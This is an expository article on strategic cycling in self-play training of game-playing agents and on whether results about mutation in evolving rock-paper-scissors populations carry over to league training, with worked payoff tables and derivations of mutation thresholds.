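# Cycling in self-play training and whether rare mutation stops it

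## Rock-paper-scissors, evolving populations and leagues of agents

Self-play trains game-playing software by having a program play against itself or copies of itself. It has produced superhuman players of chess and Go. In some games, however, self-play can cycle. The program learns a strategy, then the counter to that strategy, then the counter to the counter, and eventually returns to where it began, no stronger than before. Biologists know a similar pattern from populations in which each of three types has an advantage over one of the others. The mathematics of such populations is well developed and includes results on mutation, in which one type occasionally turns into another. It is much less clear whether those results also hold for software trained by self-play.

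### The game and its payoffs

In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, so the three strategies can't be ranked from best to worst. A game with such a cycle is called intransitive, or cyclic. The table below gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row, in the form Toupo and Strogatz (2015) used in *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*.

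| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −(1+β) | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −(1+β) |
| **Scissors** | −(1+β) | 1 | 0 |

A player gains 1 for a win and loses 1+β for a loss, where β, the payoff imbalance, is the amount by which a loss outweighs a win. When β is 0, one player's gain always equals the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum, like chess and Go. When β is 0.5, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1.5, so the two players together lose 0.5 in every decided round. When β is negative, a win adds more than a loss subtracts.

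In nature, β need not be exactly zero. Toupo and Strogatz mention the mating strategies of side-blotched lizards and three competing strains of *E. coli* as cases of cyclic competition. In such cases, the harm from losing a contest may be larger or smaller than the benefit from winning one.

### An evolving population

Classical game theory imagines a player who weighs up the options. Evolutionary game theory puts a whole population in that player's place, and each member simply follows one strategy. Strategies with high payoffs spread, by inheritance or imitation or even infection, as Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) explain in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. But the payoffs depend on which strategies are common, so every success changes the conditions for the next one. The standard model of this feedback is the replicator equation:

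dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − φ)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy i, and dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes. Strategy i earns an average payoff of fᵢ against a random member of the population, and φ is the average payoff across the whole population. A strategy's share grows if it earns more than φ and shrinks if it earns less. The bracket is multiplied by xᵢ because strategies spread by copying, so twice as many rock players produce twice as many new ones. A strategy whose share has fallen to zero therefore stays at zero, however well it would do, unless something outside the equation, such as mutation, brings it back. The equation assumes that members meet at random and that the population is infinitely large, so chance plays no part.

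A population playing the zero-sum game (β = 0) might be 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors. Each strategy's payoff is the share of the strategy it beats minus the share of the strategy that beats it, and the average payoff φ is always zero.

| | Share now | Payoff | Speed of change | Share half a time unit later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| **Paper** | 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | +0.08 | 0.24 |
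| **Scissors** | 0.20 | 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40 | −0.08 | 0.16 |

Paper has gained at the expense of scissors. Rock's share has not changed yet, but its payoff has dropped to −0.08 because paper is now more common than scissors. Rock therefore declines while paper keeps growing. Once paper outnumbers rock, scissors begin to recover, and once scissors outnumber paper, rock grows again.

What happens over many laps depends on β, and one quantity is enough to show it. Let P be the product of the three shares. P is largest, at 1/27, when the shares are equal, and it falls to zero when any strategy dies out. A general formula in Hofbauer and Sigmund's survey gives the growth of such products, and for the payoffs above it yields

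dP/dt = −β P (1 − 3S),

where S is the sum of the products of the shares taken two at a time. The bracket is positive everywhere except at equal shares, where it is zero. If β = 0, then, P never changes, and the population runs round the same closed loop for ever. If β is positive, P shrinks and the loops widen, until each strategy in turn takes over almost everything and then almost vanishes. If β is negative, P grows and the population settles at equal shares. The zero-sum game sits exactly on the border between settling down and swinging ever more widely, which is one reason why a small disturbance such as rare mutation can matter so much there.

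### Self-play and leagues

Self-play training changes an agent's policy, usually a neural network that takes in what the agent can observe and gives a probability for each possible action. After a batch of games, the learning rule adjusts the network to make actions that led to wins more likely. In the simplest version, naive self-play, the opponent is always the latest copy of the agent. The advantage, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out, is that the opponent is never far too strong or weak, so the difficulty rises with the agent's skill.

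Beating the latest copy shows that an agent has improved if strategies in the game can be ranked from weakest to strongest, but not necessarily if the game is cyclic. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* blog post (2019) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, in which an agent that currently favours rock is replaced by one that plays paper, then by one that plays scissors, and eventually by one that plays rock again. Each new version beats the one before it, so the training curve against the latest opponent looks healthy throughout the cycle.

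The usual response to cycling is to keep the old versions as opponents. A league is a pool of training agents and frozen earlier copies, which still play but no longer learn. The training program draws opponents from this pool. League training under that name comes from AlphaStar, the StarCraft II system that Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. AlphaStar's league also contains exploiters, which are agents trained to find the weaknesses of others.

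Leagues differ mainly in how they draw opponents. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe the common rules in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. Fictitious self-play draws uniformly from all past copies of the agent. It is named after fictitious play, an older procedure in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. With uniform draws, the agent plays many games against opponents it already beats almost every time. Prioritised fictitious self-play therefore weights each opponent by a function of x, the agent's probability of beating it. Suppose an agent beats three frozen copies in 90%, 50% and 10% of games. The weight x(1 − x) favours even matches, so the agent plays 58% of its games against the middle opponent and 21% against each of the other two. The weight 1 − x favours hard opponents, so it plays 60% against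 the strongest and 7% against the weakest.

*Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) describes a recent example of a small league, which trained agents for Exploding Kittens, a two-player card game with hidden hands. Each run trained one network, the learner, for 1.25 million games. Every 10,000 games, a frozen copy of the learner joined the pool of opponents and stayed there. The pool also held fixed opponents that had never been copies of the learner, two dozen or more in most runs. The learner played 64 games in a row against each opponent drawn from the pool. In 70% of draws, opponents that the learner had recently beaten about half the time were more likely to be chosen. In the other 30%, all opponents were equally likely.

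The finished agents still had no strict ranking in which each agent beat everyone below it. In a tournament among 50 of them, 15% of the possible trios from the top 20 formed a cycle, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Deciding every pairing by coin toss would have given 25%. Some of the cycles may be due to chance, since each pair played only 500 games and many pairings were close, but in 26 of the 190 pairings among the top 20, the lower-rated agent won by a clear margin. These cycles show that the game makes cycling during training possible, but they don't prove that it happened.

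### Equilibrium, exploitability and what a run leaves behind

A better measure of strength than beating the latest opponent has to account for all possible opponents. Game theory provides one through the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is the uniform mixture, in which each player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probability one third. Against such an opponent, all three choices earn −β/3 on average, which is zero in the zero-sum game, so neither player gains by switching. The same idea applies to a population if its shares are treated as probabilities. Equal shares are then a resting point of the replicator equation, but the behaviour of P shows that a population that starts elsewhere may never reach them.

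Exploitability measures distance from equilibrium in terms of payoffs. For two-player zero-sum games, Abe, Sakamoto and Iwasaki (2022) define it in *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games* as the most player 1 could earn against player 2's current strategy plus the most player 2 could earn against player 1's. At a Nash equilibrium the sum is zero. If both players in rock-paper-scissors choose rock 60% of the time and split the rest evenly, each could earn at most 0.4 by always playing paper, so the exploitability is 0.8. If both always play rock, it is 2, the highest value possible in this game. In games that aren't zero-sum, the players' current earnings must be subtracted, or the measure would not be zero at equilibrium.

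Exploitability can be measured for either the last iterate, which is the policy an agent holds at the end of training, or the time average, which is the average of all the policies it held along the way. Suppose two agents each spend equal time playing rock, paper and scissors, and both are playing scissors when training ends. Their last iterates have an exploitability of 2, while their time averages are the uniform mixture, which has an exploitability of 0.

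The example is artificial, but the same gap appears in the zero-sum game, where the population moves around a closed loop and never settles at the equilibrium, yet its average over one lap is exactly that equilibrium. After a lap, every strategy's share is back at its starting value, so its growth rate, fᵢ − φ, must average zero over the lap. Since φ is always zero in this game, each strategy's average payoff is also zero. Payoffs here are differences between shares, so the average shares must all be equal, as they are at the equilibrium.

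Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved a far more general version in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*. Their result covers a family of learning rules, including the replicator equation, in which each player favours the actions that have earned the highest payoffs so far, while a penalty keeps the choice spread out. In two-player zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action, almost every path of play repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, while the time averages converge to equilibrium. The result applies to learning in continuous time, an idealisation of the finite steps of real training. Outside zero-sum games, Hofbauer and Sigmund note that the time average may also fail to converge if the population's swings bring one strategy after another ever closer to extinction, as they do when β is positive.

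Engineers usually care about the last iterate. Savcı (2026) observes in *GARIP* that deep multi-agent training keeps the last network rather than an average over the run. Averaging is awkward with neural networks because a network with the average of two networks' weights does not generally play a mixture of their strategies. One could instead pick a past network at random for each game, but that requires storing all of them.

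Some developers keep the best version instead of the last. Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, trained agents for the card game Gin Rummy and found that they got weaker if self-play continued past their peak. They tested the agent at intervals and kept a copy whenever it improved. This worked because they had built a strong rule-based player to test against, which the agents never met in training. Few games have such a player, and ranking the agents against each other is a doubtful substitute when they beat each other in circles. In Ananda Kumar's tournament, for example, the agent that won the most games came only eighth by the number of opponents it beat. Keeping the best copy also doesn't recover the computing time spent after the peak.

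That time can represent a lot of computation. AlphaStar trained 12 agents at once, each on 32 specialised chips, for 44 days. According to its developers' measurements, that run did not cycle, but cycling in a run of that size would waste a great deal of computation. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also covers several methods that train language models through self-play, and notes that strategic cycling can make their progress hard to measure. However, not all self-play cycles. Savcı tried a remedy for cycling in several games and found an advantage only in those where naive self-play cycled.

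### The question

Evolutionary game theory can predict what happens to the cycle when a population playing a cyclic game follows the replicator equation and each strategy mutates into each other strategy at a small rate μ. The outcome depends on β, μ and the size of the population. A league also contains competing strategies, and it receives new ones whenever the learner changes, a fresh copy joins the pool, or a developer adds or resets an agent. If the results on mutation carry over to leagues, a developer could use them to work out how many new strategies a league needs, and of what kind, for its agents to stop cycling.

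A league of agents resembles an evolving population only in part. A successful strategy in a population multiplies, but a frozen copy in a league like Ananda Kumar's neither multiplies nor dies out, and its influence depends on how often the matchmaking rule selects it. Mutation also doesn't favor strategies that would win. In the simplest models, rock is as likely to mutate into paper as into scissors, whatever the rest of the population is playing. Most new agents in a league, by contrast, have been trained to win.

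## What counts as cycling, and how it is measured

Researchers use the word "cycling" for at least four things. A ring is a set of agents in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. In a return, training brings the agent back to strategies it played earlier. Forgetting means the agent loses to its past versions. Stagnation means training does not improve the agent's play against opponents from outside the run.

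Any of these can occur without some of the others. For instance, a game may contain rings that training never reaches. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved that Go contains a ring of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. A player following one of them uses the opening moves to encode an identification number in stones on one half of the board. The player then reads the opponent's number, and a fixed table determines which player loses on purpose. Nobody trying to win would play Go this way, and these strategies did not stop self-play from producing superhuman Go programs.

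An agent that alternates between two equally good chess openings keeps returning to earlier strategies, but it may never lose to its old versions. An agent that gets weaker loses to its old versions even in a game without rings, where each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. An agent can also beat all its past versions and still stagnate if it has learned to exploit a mistake that they share and outside opponents don't make.

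In self-play, forgetting often comes with a ring of versions, in which each version beats the one before it but the latest loses to the first.

Simione and Nolfi (2019) draw a similar distinction for evolving competitors. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against those from earlier generations, and global progress is improvement against new ones. Forgetting is thus a failure of historical progress, and stagnation is a failure of global progress. They report that earlier experiments had shown no long-term global progress, and that the populations usually kept abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies.

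### Skill and rings in the payoffs

Most games reward skill and also contain some rings. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that the payoffs of any symmetric two-player zero-sum game split into a transitive part, which reflects skill, and a cyclic part. Let φ(v, w) be the payoff to agent v against agent w, taken here as the share of games v wins minus the share it loses. Then

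φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w).

The rating f(v) is v's average payoff against the whole set of agents, including a tie with itself. The difference between two agents' ratings is the transitive part of the payoff between them, and the remainder, c, is the cyclic part. For each agent, c averages zero over all opponents, so an agent that does better against some opponents than the ratings imply must do worse against others.

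The table splits the payoffs of two sets of three agents. In both sets, A is rated 0.2, B is rated 0 and C is rated −0.2.

| | A against B | B against C | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transitive part, both sets** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Cyclic part, ranked set** | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Payoff, ranked set** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Cyclic part, ring set** | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Payoff, ring set** | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

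In the ranked set, A beats both B and C, and B beats C. In the ring set, A still beats B and B still beats C, but C beats A in 55% of games. A cyclic part therefore produces a ring only if it outweighs the difference in skill. The ratings do not distinguish the two sets.

Elo ratings, which are standard in chess, have the same limitation. Elo's formula turns the difference between two ratings into a probability of winning:

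P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w)))),

where α is a positive constant that sets the scale. An agent that wins more than half its games against another must have the higher rating. Around a ring, every agent would need a higher rating than the one it beats, and so a higher rating than itself. For plain rock, paper and scissors players, the best Elo can do is to give all three the same rating. It then predicts an even match in every pairing, although paper beats rock every time.

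The split also depends on which agents are in the set. With one rock, one paper and one scissors player, every average payoff is zero. Adding a second scissors player raises rock's average to 0.25 and lowers paper's to −0.25, although the game has not changed. Training runs leave many nearly identical copies of an agent, so ratings calculated from them partly reflect how long the agent spent on each strategy.

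### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues also devised a game with no transitive part at all. In the disc game, each agent is a point in a disc, with coordinates (v₁, v₂), and its payoff against another agent is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

If the disc has a radius of 1, payoffs run from −1 to 1. Positions on the rim can be described as hours on a clock face. An agent on the rim beats all agents less than six hours behind it, loses to all agents less than six hours ahead, and ties with the one opposite. The best reply to any agent on the rim is three hours ahead of it. Self-play that starts at 12 o'clock and always finds the best reply moves to 3, 6, 9, and then back to 12, even though each new agent beats the last by the largest possible margin.

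Real training moves in smaller steps. The table shows an agent that advances one hour at a time, so version 3 is at 3 o'clock.

| | Against previous version | Against starting agent | Average against all earlier versions | Worst result against an earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Version 3** | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| **Version 6** | 0.50 | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |
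| **Version 9** | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.15 | −1.00 |
| **Version 12** | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |

Every version beats its predecessor in 75% of games, which equals a 191-point lead on the usual Elo scale. A developer who rated each version only by its games against the previous one would calculate a gain of 2,290 points over a full cycle, even though the agent had returned to its starting strategy.

The agent does not improve as it cycles. Every agent's payoffs average zero over the disc, and a best reply earns 1 against any agent on the rim, so exploitability there stays at its maximum of 2. Only the agent at the centre, which ties with every other agent, is unexploitable, and self-play moves away from it. When an agent plays a copy of itself, its payoff rises fastest at right angles to the line from the centre. A step in that direction of η times the agent's distance from the centre multiplies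 that distance by √(1 + η²), so the agent spirals outwards until it reaches the rim.

Czarnecki and colleagues found in simulations that learning in the disc game cycled regardless of the size of the opponent population. Even naive self-play converged in a game whose results followed Elo's formula.

### Measures that use the run's own checkpoints

Checkpoints are copies of the agent saved at intervals during training. Playing every checkpoint against every other gives a table of win rates, from which several measures can be computed.

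Playing each checkpoint against every earlier one can detect forgetting. A win rate reliably below 50% means the agent has lost an advantage or never had one. Averaging the win rates can hide these losses. Version 9 in the disc game has a positive average against its past, although it loses every game to the starting agent. The minimum win rate against the past catches such cases, but it needs many games per pairing. If an agent is exactly as strong as 100 earlier versions and plays 30 games against each, its lowest measured win rate will typically be about 27% by chance.

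The direct test for rings is to count how many trios of agents form one. Among 20 agents, at most 29% of trios can form rings, and the limit approaches 25% for larger sets. The 15% that Ananda Kumar found among the top 20 Exploding Kittens agents is therefore about half the maximum. If ties are common, the count can miss longer rings. For example, the disc-game agents at 12, 3, 6 and 9 o'clock form a ring of four, but any three of them include a pair that ties, so the count is zero.

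The Nash mixture over all checkpoints comes from a game in which each player picks a checkpoint. It weights the checkpoints so that no single one beats the weighted mixture on average. If the latest checkpoint beats all the others, it receives all the weight. Weight on older checkpoints means that the latest fails to beat at least one of them, which points to forgetting. A ring among the strongest checkpoints spreads the weight across its members. Duplicates distort average payoffs but not the mixture, since two identical scissors players share the weight that one would get. But weight can also spread over checkpoints that only tie, so Balduzzi and colleagues add up the winning margins between members of the mixture, weighted by how often each pair would meet. The sum is zero if they all tie and positive otherwise.

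None of these measures directly detects a return, because that requires comparing how the agents play. They also can't reveal a ring if one of its members is missing. For example, a run that has produced only rock and paper players looks like steady progress until a scissors player is tested against them.

### Measures that use outside opponents

A freshly trained opponent can expose a weakness that the existing opponents miss. The developer freezes a checkpoint and trains a new agent solely to beat it. The new agent's winnings give a lower bound on how much a perfect opponent could win, because training may miss the best reply. If that figure stays high from one checkpoint to the next, the run has stagnated against its worst-case opponent, though it may still have improved against others. The test does not detect whether checkpoints beat one another in a ring or whether training returns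 to earlier strategies.

Testing against held-out opponents, which the agent never meets in training, detects stagnation more broadly, but the results depend on which opponents are chosen. In the disc game, a single held-out opponent at 12 o'clock would make versions 1 to 3 look like rapid progress and version 9 look like a collapse. With held-out opponents at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, the average result would be zero for every version on the rim.

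### The Red Queen and the problem of moving opponents

Biologists and computer scientists met the same problem in evolving populations well before modern self-play. Cliff and Miller addressed it in *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), in which they evolved simulated pursuers and evaders controlled by neural networks. The title refers to the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. If both sides improve together, the pursuers' success rate may not change, so it can't be used to tell progress from cycling.

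One way to detect cycling after a run is to have the best individual of each generation play the best opponent from its own generation and from every earlier one. A grid shows each result as a shaded cell. If progress was steady, the shading should change smoothly, because individuals win by more against older opponents. If there was regular cycling, the shading should form diagonal bands, because wins and losses alternate as the opponents get older.

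In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) found that real grids seldom look like either ideal. Of 22 grids they collected from the literature, eight showed progress and four showed no progress. The other ten had an irregular "tartan" pattern of lines and rectangles, and none of the 22 had regular bands.

To find out what a tartan pattern means, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of rock-paper-scissors players against each other for 256 generations. When three numbers encoded each player's probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors, the populations cycled about every 40 generations and the grid showed diagonal bands. They then replaced the numbers with small programs that chose each move based on the opponent's last one. Mutations in these programs tended to have either no effect or a large one. The populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the grid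 showed a tartan pattern.

In a third experiment, Cartlidge and Bullock let the programs reproduce at random, regardless of their scores. The grid was again tartan, even though the populations were only drifting. Cycling differed from drift in the order of events. With selection, whenever the best player in one population favoured rock, the best player in the other went on to favour paper. This sequence did not appear under drift. Cartlidge and Bullock therefore use "cycling" only for systems that repeatedly enter similar states in a similar order.

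### Seeing the cycles of naive self-play

Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, applied such a grid to neural networks. Each game was ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the player with the higher total score won. Agents could remember the last three rounds and so exploit an opponent's habits, which leaves some room for skill, but the game remains highly cyclic. The researchers saved a checkpoint after every network update, 100 per run, and played 30 games between each pair.

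Under naive self-play, each checkpoint tended to beat those just before it but alternately won and lost against older ones, which shows both forgetting and rings. The Nash mixture was spread thinly, with no checkpoint holding more than about 3% of the weight. When training drew opponents uniformly from the whole history, each checkpoint beat most of its predecessors, and the most recent checkpoints had the most weight in the mixture. When training drew opponents only from the later half, the agent beat the versions in that half but lost to those that had just dropped out of it. Each grid comes from a single run, though Hernandez and colleagues describe the runs as representative.

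They also looked for returns to earlier strategies by recording the sequence of moves in each training game and projecting the sequences onto a map, where similar games lie close together. Games by players who chose only rock, only paper or only scissors served as landmarks. The agent trained against its whole history visited the three landmarks in turn. For example, it moved towards paper as rock-like copies accumulated among its opponents. Together with the grid, this suggests that an agent can return to earlier strategies without forgetting how to beat most of its past versions. The evidence is tentative, because the maps and grids came from separate runs with different settings. The maps are also hard to read by eye. The 2020 version of the paper describes naive self-play's path as cyclic, while the journal version calls it erratic.

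To compare training methods, Hernandez and colleagues used a measure from Balduzzi and colleagues called relative population performance. It is the payoff when each side plays the optimal mixture of its own checkpoints. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, it was near zero for every pair of methods. Naive self-play soon produced rock, paper and scissors players, and a mixture of those three is enough for an equilibrium. The measure assesses a run's whole collection of checkpoints, so a good score is little evidence that the last network is strong.

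For the journal version, Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2022) added Connect Four, a game in which skill matters far more. Agents that trained only against the later half of their history still lost to versions that had just dropped out of that half. The researchers suggest that Connect Four may have a cyclic component, or that the neural networks may introduce one.

The Connect Four results also show that how consistently an agent beats its predecessors is a poor guide to its strength against other agents. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a method that trains each new agent to beat the Nash mixture of the existing ones. Agents trained against their whole history beat their predecessors more consistently than PSRO agents did, but in direct comparison the PSRO agents were stronger by about 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1.

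## What mutation does in a very large population

Mutation adds a small, steady supply of players to every strategy, regardless of its payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, this supply either ends the cycle or limits its size, depending on the mutation rate μ and the payoff imbalance β. These results assume an infinitely large population. In a finite one, random variation keeps changing each strategy's share of the population, even where the equations predict constant shares.

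### The cycle without mutation

Without mutation, the population's loops shrink if β is negative, stay closed if it is zero and widen if it is positive. Hofbauer and Sigmund give a similar rule, a theorem by Zeeman, that also covers games in which the payoffs differ between pairings, such as when paper gains more from beating rock than scissors gain from beating paper. If ties are worth nothing, the population settles when the product of the three winning payoffs is greater than the product of the three losses, and its loops widen when it is smaller. In a zero-sum game each loss equals the matching gain, so the two products are equal and the loops stay closed, even if the stakes differ between pairings.

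The population swings outward toward a heteroclinic cycle, a path that runs from almost all rock to almost all paper to almost all scissors and back, and it stays longer near each state on every lap. While nearly everyone plays rock, scissors players decline at a rate of 1+β. Once paper has taken over, they recover at a rate of 1, so they need 1+β times as long to recover as they spent declining. Each stay therefore lasts about 1+β times as long as the one before. With β = 0.225, a full lap of three stays takes about 84% longer than the previous lap.

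Hofbauer and Sigmund note that no replicator equation with three strategies has a limit cycle, a closed path of fixed size that nearby paths approach. Selection alone therefore can't make the population settle into a limit cycle in this game, but selection and mutation together can.

### The replicator-mutator equation

Suppose each strategy turns into each of the other two at rate μ. Rock then loses 2μ times its own share and gains μ times the combined share of paper and scissors. Since the shares add up to 1, the net change is μ(1 − 3x), where x is rock's share. The same holds for the other strategies, and adding this term to the replicator equation gives the replicator-mutator equation:

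dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − φ) + μ (1 − 3xᵢ)

The new term is positive for a strategy with less than a third of the population and negative for one with more, so it pulls the population towards equal shares. It also brings back extinct strategies at rate μ. The table adds mutation at μ = 0.01 to the earlier zero-sum example, in which 60% of the population plays rock.

| | Share | Change from selection | Change from mutation | Total |
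|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0.60 | 0 | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| **Paper** | 0.20 | +0.080 | +0.004 | +0.084 |
| **Scissors** | 0.20 | −0.080 | +0.004 | −0.076 |

Selection in the zero-sum game only moves the population around its loop, while mutation pulls it inwards at every point on the loop. This inward pull adds up from lap to lap, even though mutation looks negligible beside selection here and even speeds up the rise of paper.

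### How much mutation ends the cycle

Mobilia (2009) calculated the mutation rate needed to stop the cycle in *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations*. The calculation linearises the equation, which means keeping only the terms that matter when the population is close to equal shares.

Let u stand for the amount by which a share differs from one third, so that rock's share is 1/3 + u(R), and likewise for paper and scissors. The three deviations add up to zero. Rock's payoff changes by u(S) − (1+β)u(P), because rock beats scissors and loses to paper. The average payoff φ does not change to first order, since equal shares are the point where it peaks or bottoms out. Rock's deviation therefore follows

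du(R)/dt = ⅓ [u(S) − (1+β) u(P)] − 3μ u(R).

Because u(P) + u(S) = −u(R), the right-hand side can be rearranged into a part that depends on rock's own deviation and a part that depends on the difference between the other two:

du(R)/dt = (β/6 − 3μ) u(R) + ((2+β)/6) (u(S) − u(P)).

The equations for paper and scissors have the same form. The part with the difference moves the population round the centre. It has no effect on the distance from the centre: multiplying each equation by its own deviation and adding all three makes these parts cancel. If D is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations, what remains is

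dD/dt = (β/6 − 3μ) D.

The population thus circles at (2+β)/(2√3) radians per unit of time, while its distance from equal shares grows or shrinks at a rate of β/6 − 3μ. The two effects balance at

μ = β/18.

Above this threshold the swings die out, and below it they grow. For β = 0.225 the threshold is 0.0125.

The term β/6 comes from ties. A tie gives both players 0, while the players in a decided round lose an average of β/2 each. A strategy that has become too common meets itself more often and therefore ties more often. If β is positive, ties are an advantage, so the strategy's lead grows. If β is negative, they are a disadvantage, and the lead shrinks.

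For positive β, the payoffs destabilise the mixture of all three strategies, and any mutation lowers the rate at which deviations from the mixture grow. Toupo and Strogatz describe their main result as showing that arbitrarily small mutation rates can destabilise the mixture, which is easy to misread as saying that mutation causes the instability.

### The limit cycle below the threshold

If μ is between zero and β/18, the population moves away from equal shares but can't reach the edge, because mutation keeps replenishing any strategy that is about to vanish. There is no other resting point. The path also can't cross itself, because the current shares determine where the population goes next. The population therefore spirals outward toward a closed loop, the limit cycle, while populations that start outside the loop spiral inward toward it.

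As the mutation rate μ falls below the threshold, a resting point that used to attract the population starts to repel it. The population keeps circling, and a loop appears around the point. This change is a Hopf bifurcation. In rock-paper-scissors, the loop grows from zero size at the threshold as μ falls further.

Mobilia solved the equations numerically for β = 0.225, starting from 25% rock, 40% paper and 35% scissors.

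| Mutation rate | Growth rate near equal shares | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | +0.0375 | Shares jump between almost 0 and almost 1, with a long period |
| **0.001** | +0.0345 | Regular swings, still almost from 0 to 1, with a much shorter period |
| **0.01** | +0.0075 | Regular swings around one third, about 10 time units per lap |
| **0.02** | −0.0225 | Swings die out and the shares settle at one third |

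At μ = 0.02, the distance from equal shares shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 44 time units, or four and a half laps.

Near the threshold, Mobilia's formula for the size of the limit cycle implies that each share swings by about

0.47 √(1 − 18μ/β)

on either side of one third. The square root makes the last part of the approach to the threshold the most effective. At 80% of the threshold, where the run with μ = 0.01 lies, each share still swings by about 20 percentage points either way. At 99% of the threshold the swing is about 5 points. Exactly at the threshold the population does settle, but its swings shrink only with the square root of time. With β = 0.225, a swing of about 5 percentage points would remain after 1,000 time units, or roughly 100 laps.

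The formula no longer applies at very low mutation rates, but the length of a lap can still be estimated. While rock dominates, mutation stops the share of scissors from falling indefinitely and keeps it near μ. Scissors therefore need about ln(1/μ) time units to recover once paper has taken over. As a result, laps stop getting longer, and making mutation ten times rarer adds only about 7 time units to each lap.

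When β is clearly positive, rare mutation only replaces the heteroclinic cycle with a limit cycle. All three strategies survive and the cycle settles into a regular period, but at any moment the population may still be playing almost only rock, so an opponent who plays paper would win nearly every round.

### Slow damping in the zero-sum game

For β = 0 the threshold is zero, so any positive mutation rate ends the cycle. This holds from every starting point, not only close to equal shares. Selection leaves the product P of the three shares unchanged in this game, so only mutation affects it:

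dP/dt = μ (S − 9P),

where S is again the sum of the products of the shares taken two at a time. The right-hand side is positive except at equal shares, so P keeps rising until the population gets there.

The damping can take a long time. The distance from equal shares shrinks at a rate of 3μ, and one lap takes about 10.9 time units.

| Mutation rate | Time for the swing to shrink by a factor of e | Laps |
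|---|---|---|
| **0.0001** | 3,333 | 306 |
| **0.001** | 333 | 31 |
| **0.01** | 33 | 3 |

Shrinking the swing to 1% of its original size takes 4.6 times as long, or about 141 laps at μ = 0.001. Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019), in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation*, warn that a population with a low mutation rate can seem to cycle indefinitely if observers watch it too briefly. A population that shows no visible damping over a dozen laps may therefore still settle eventually.

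The zero-sum result is also sensitive to the payoffs. At μ = 0.001, the swings persist once β exceeds 0.018, which means a loss subtracts over 1.8% more than a win adds. Chess and Go are exactly zero-sum, but another game could easily look zero-sum and miss the condition by that much.

### Two populations

So far all players have come from one population, but many contests have two sides, such as pursuers and evaders, that evolve separately. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, studied rock-paper-scissors between two such populations. They built on work by Sato and colleagues, who had shown that the zero-sum version can be chaotic without mutation, meaning that tiny differences in the starting shares lead to quite different paths.

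Mutation removes the chaos. If every strategy mutates into every other at rate μ₁ in one population and μ₂ in the other, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks at a rate of 1.5(μ₁ + μ₂). When both rates equal μ, this is 3μ, the same as in a single population. Mutation in only one population also removes the chaos, but the distance shrinks half as fast as when both mutate at that rate.

Outside the zero-sum case, the equilibrium is harder to stabilise with two populations than with one. If both populations play the same game and mutate at the same rate, linearising the equations gives a growth rate of |β|/6 − 3μ. A negative β lets a single population settle without mutation, but here it is as destabilising as a positive one. In a run by Chakraborty and colleagues with β = −0.97, the populations kept oscillating at a mutation rate of 0.05, as the formula predicts for rates below 0.054. A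 run with β = 0.75 and the same mutation rate, in which rock mutated into paper and only that mutation occurred, was chaotic, so mutation does not always replace irregular behaviour with a regular cycle.

### Which strategy mutates into which

Mutation need not be symmetrical. Each of the three strategies can mutate into either of the others, which gives six pathways, and Toupo and Strogatz studied cases where only some of them are open. In the simplest patterns, every strategy gains as many players as it loses when the shares are equal, so equal shares remain a resting point. In these patterns, the threshold is β divided by three times the number of open pathways.

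| Open pathways | Number | Threshold | Threshold at β = 0.225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock to paper and back** | 2 | β/6 | 0.0375 |
| **Rock to paper to scissors to rock** | 3 | β/9 | 0.0250 |
| **Rock to paper and back, paper to scissors and back** | 4 | β/12 | 0.0188 |
| **All** | 6 | β/18 | 0.0125 |

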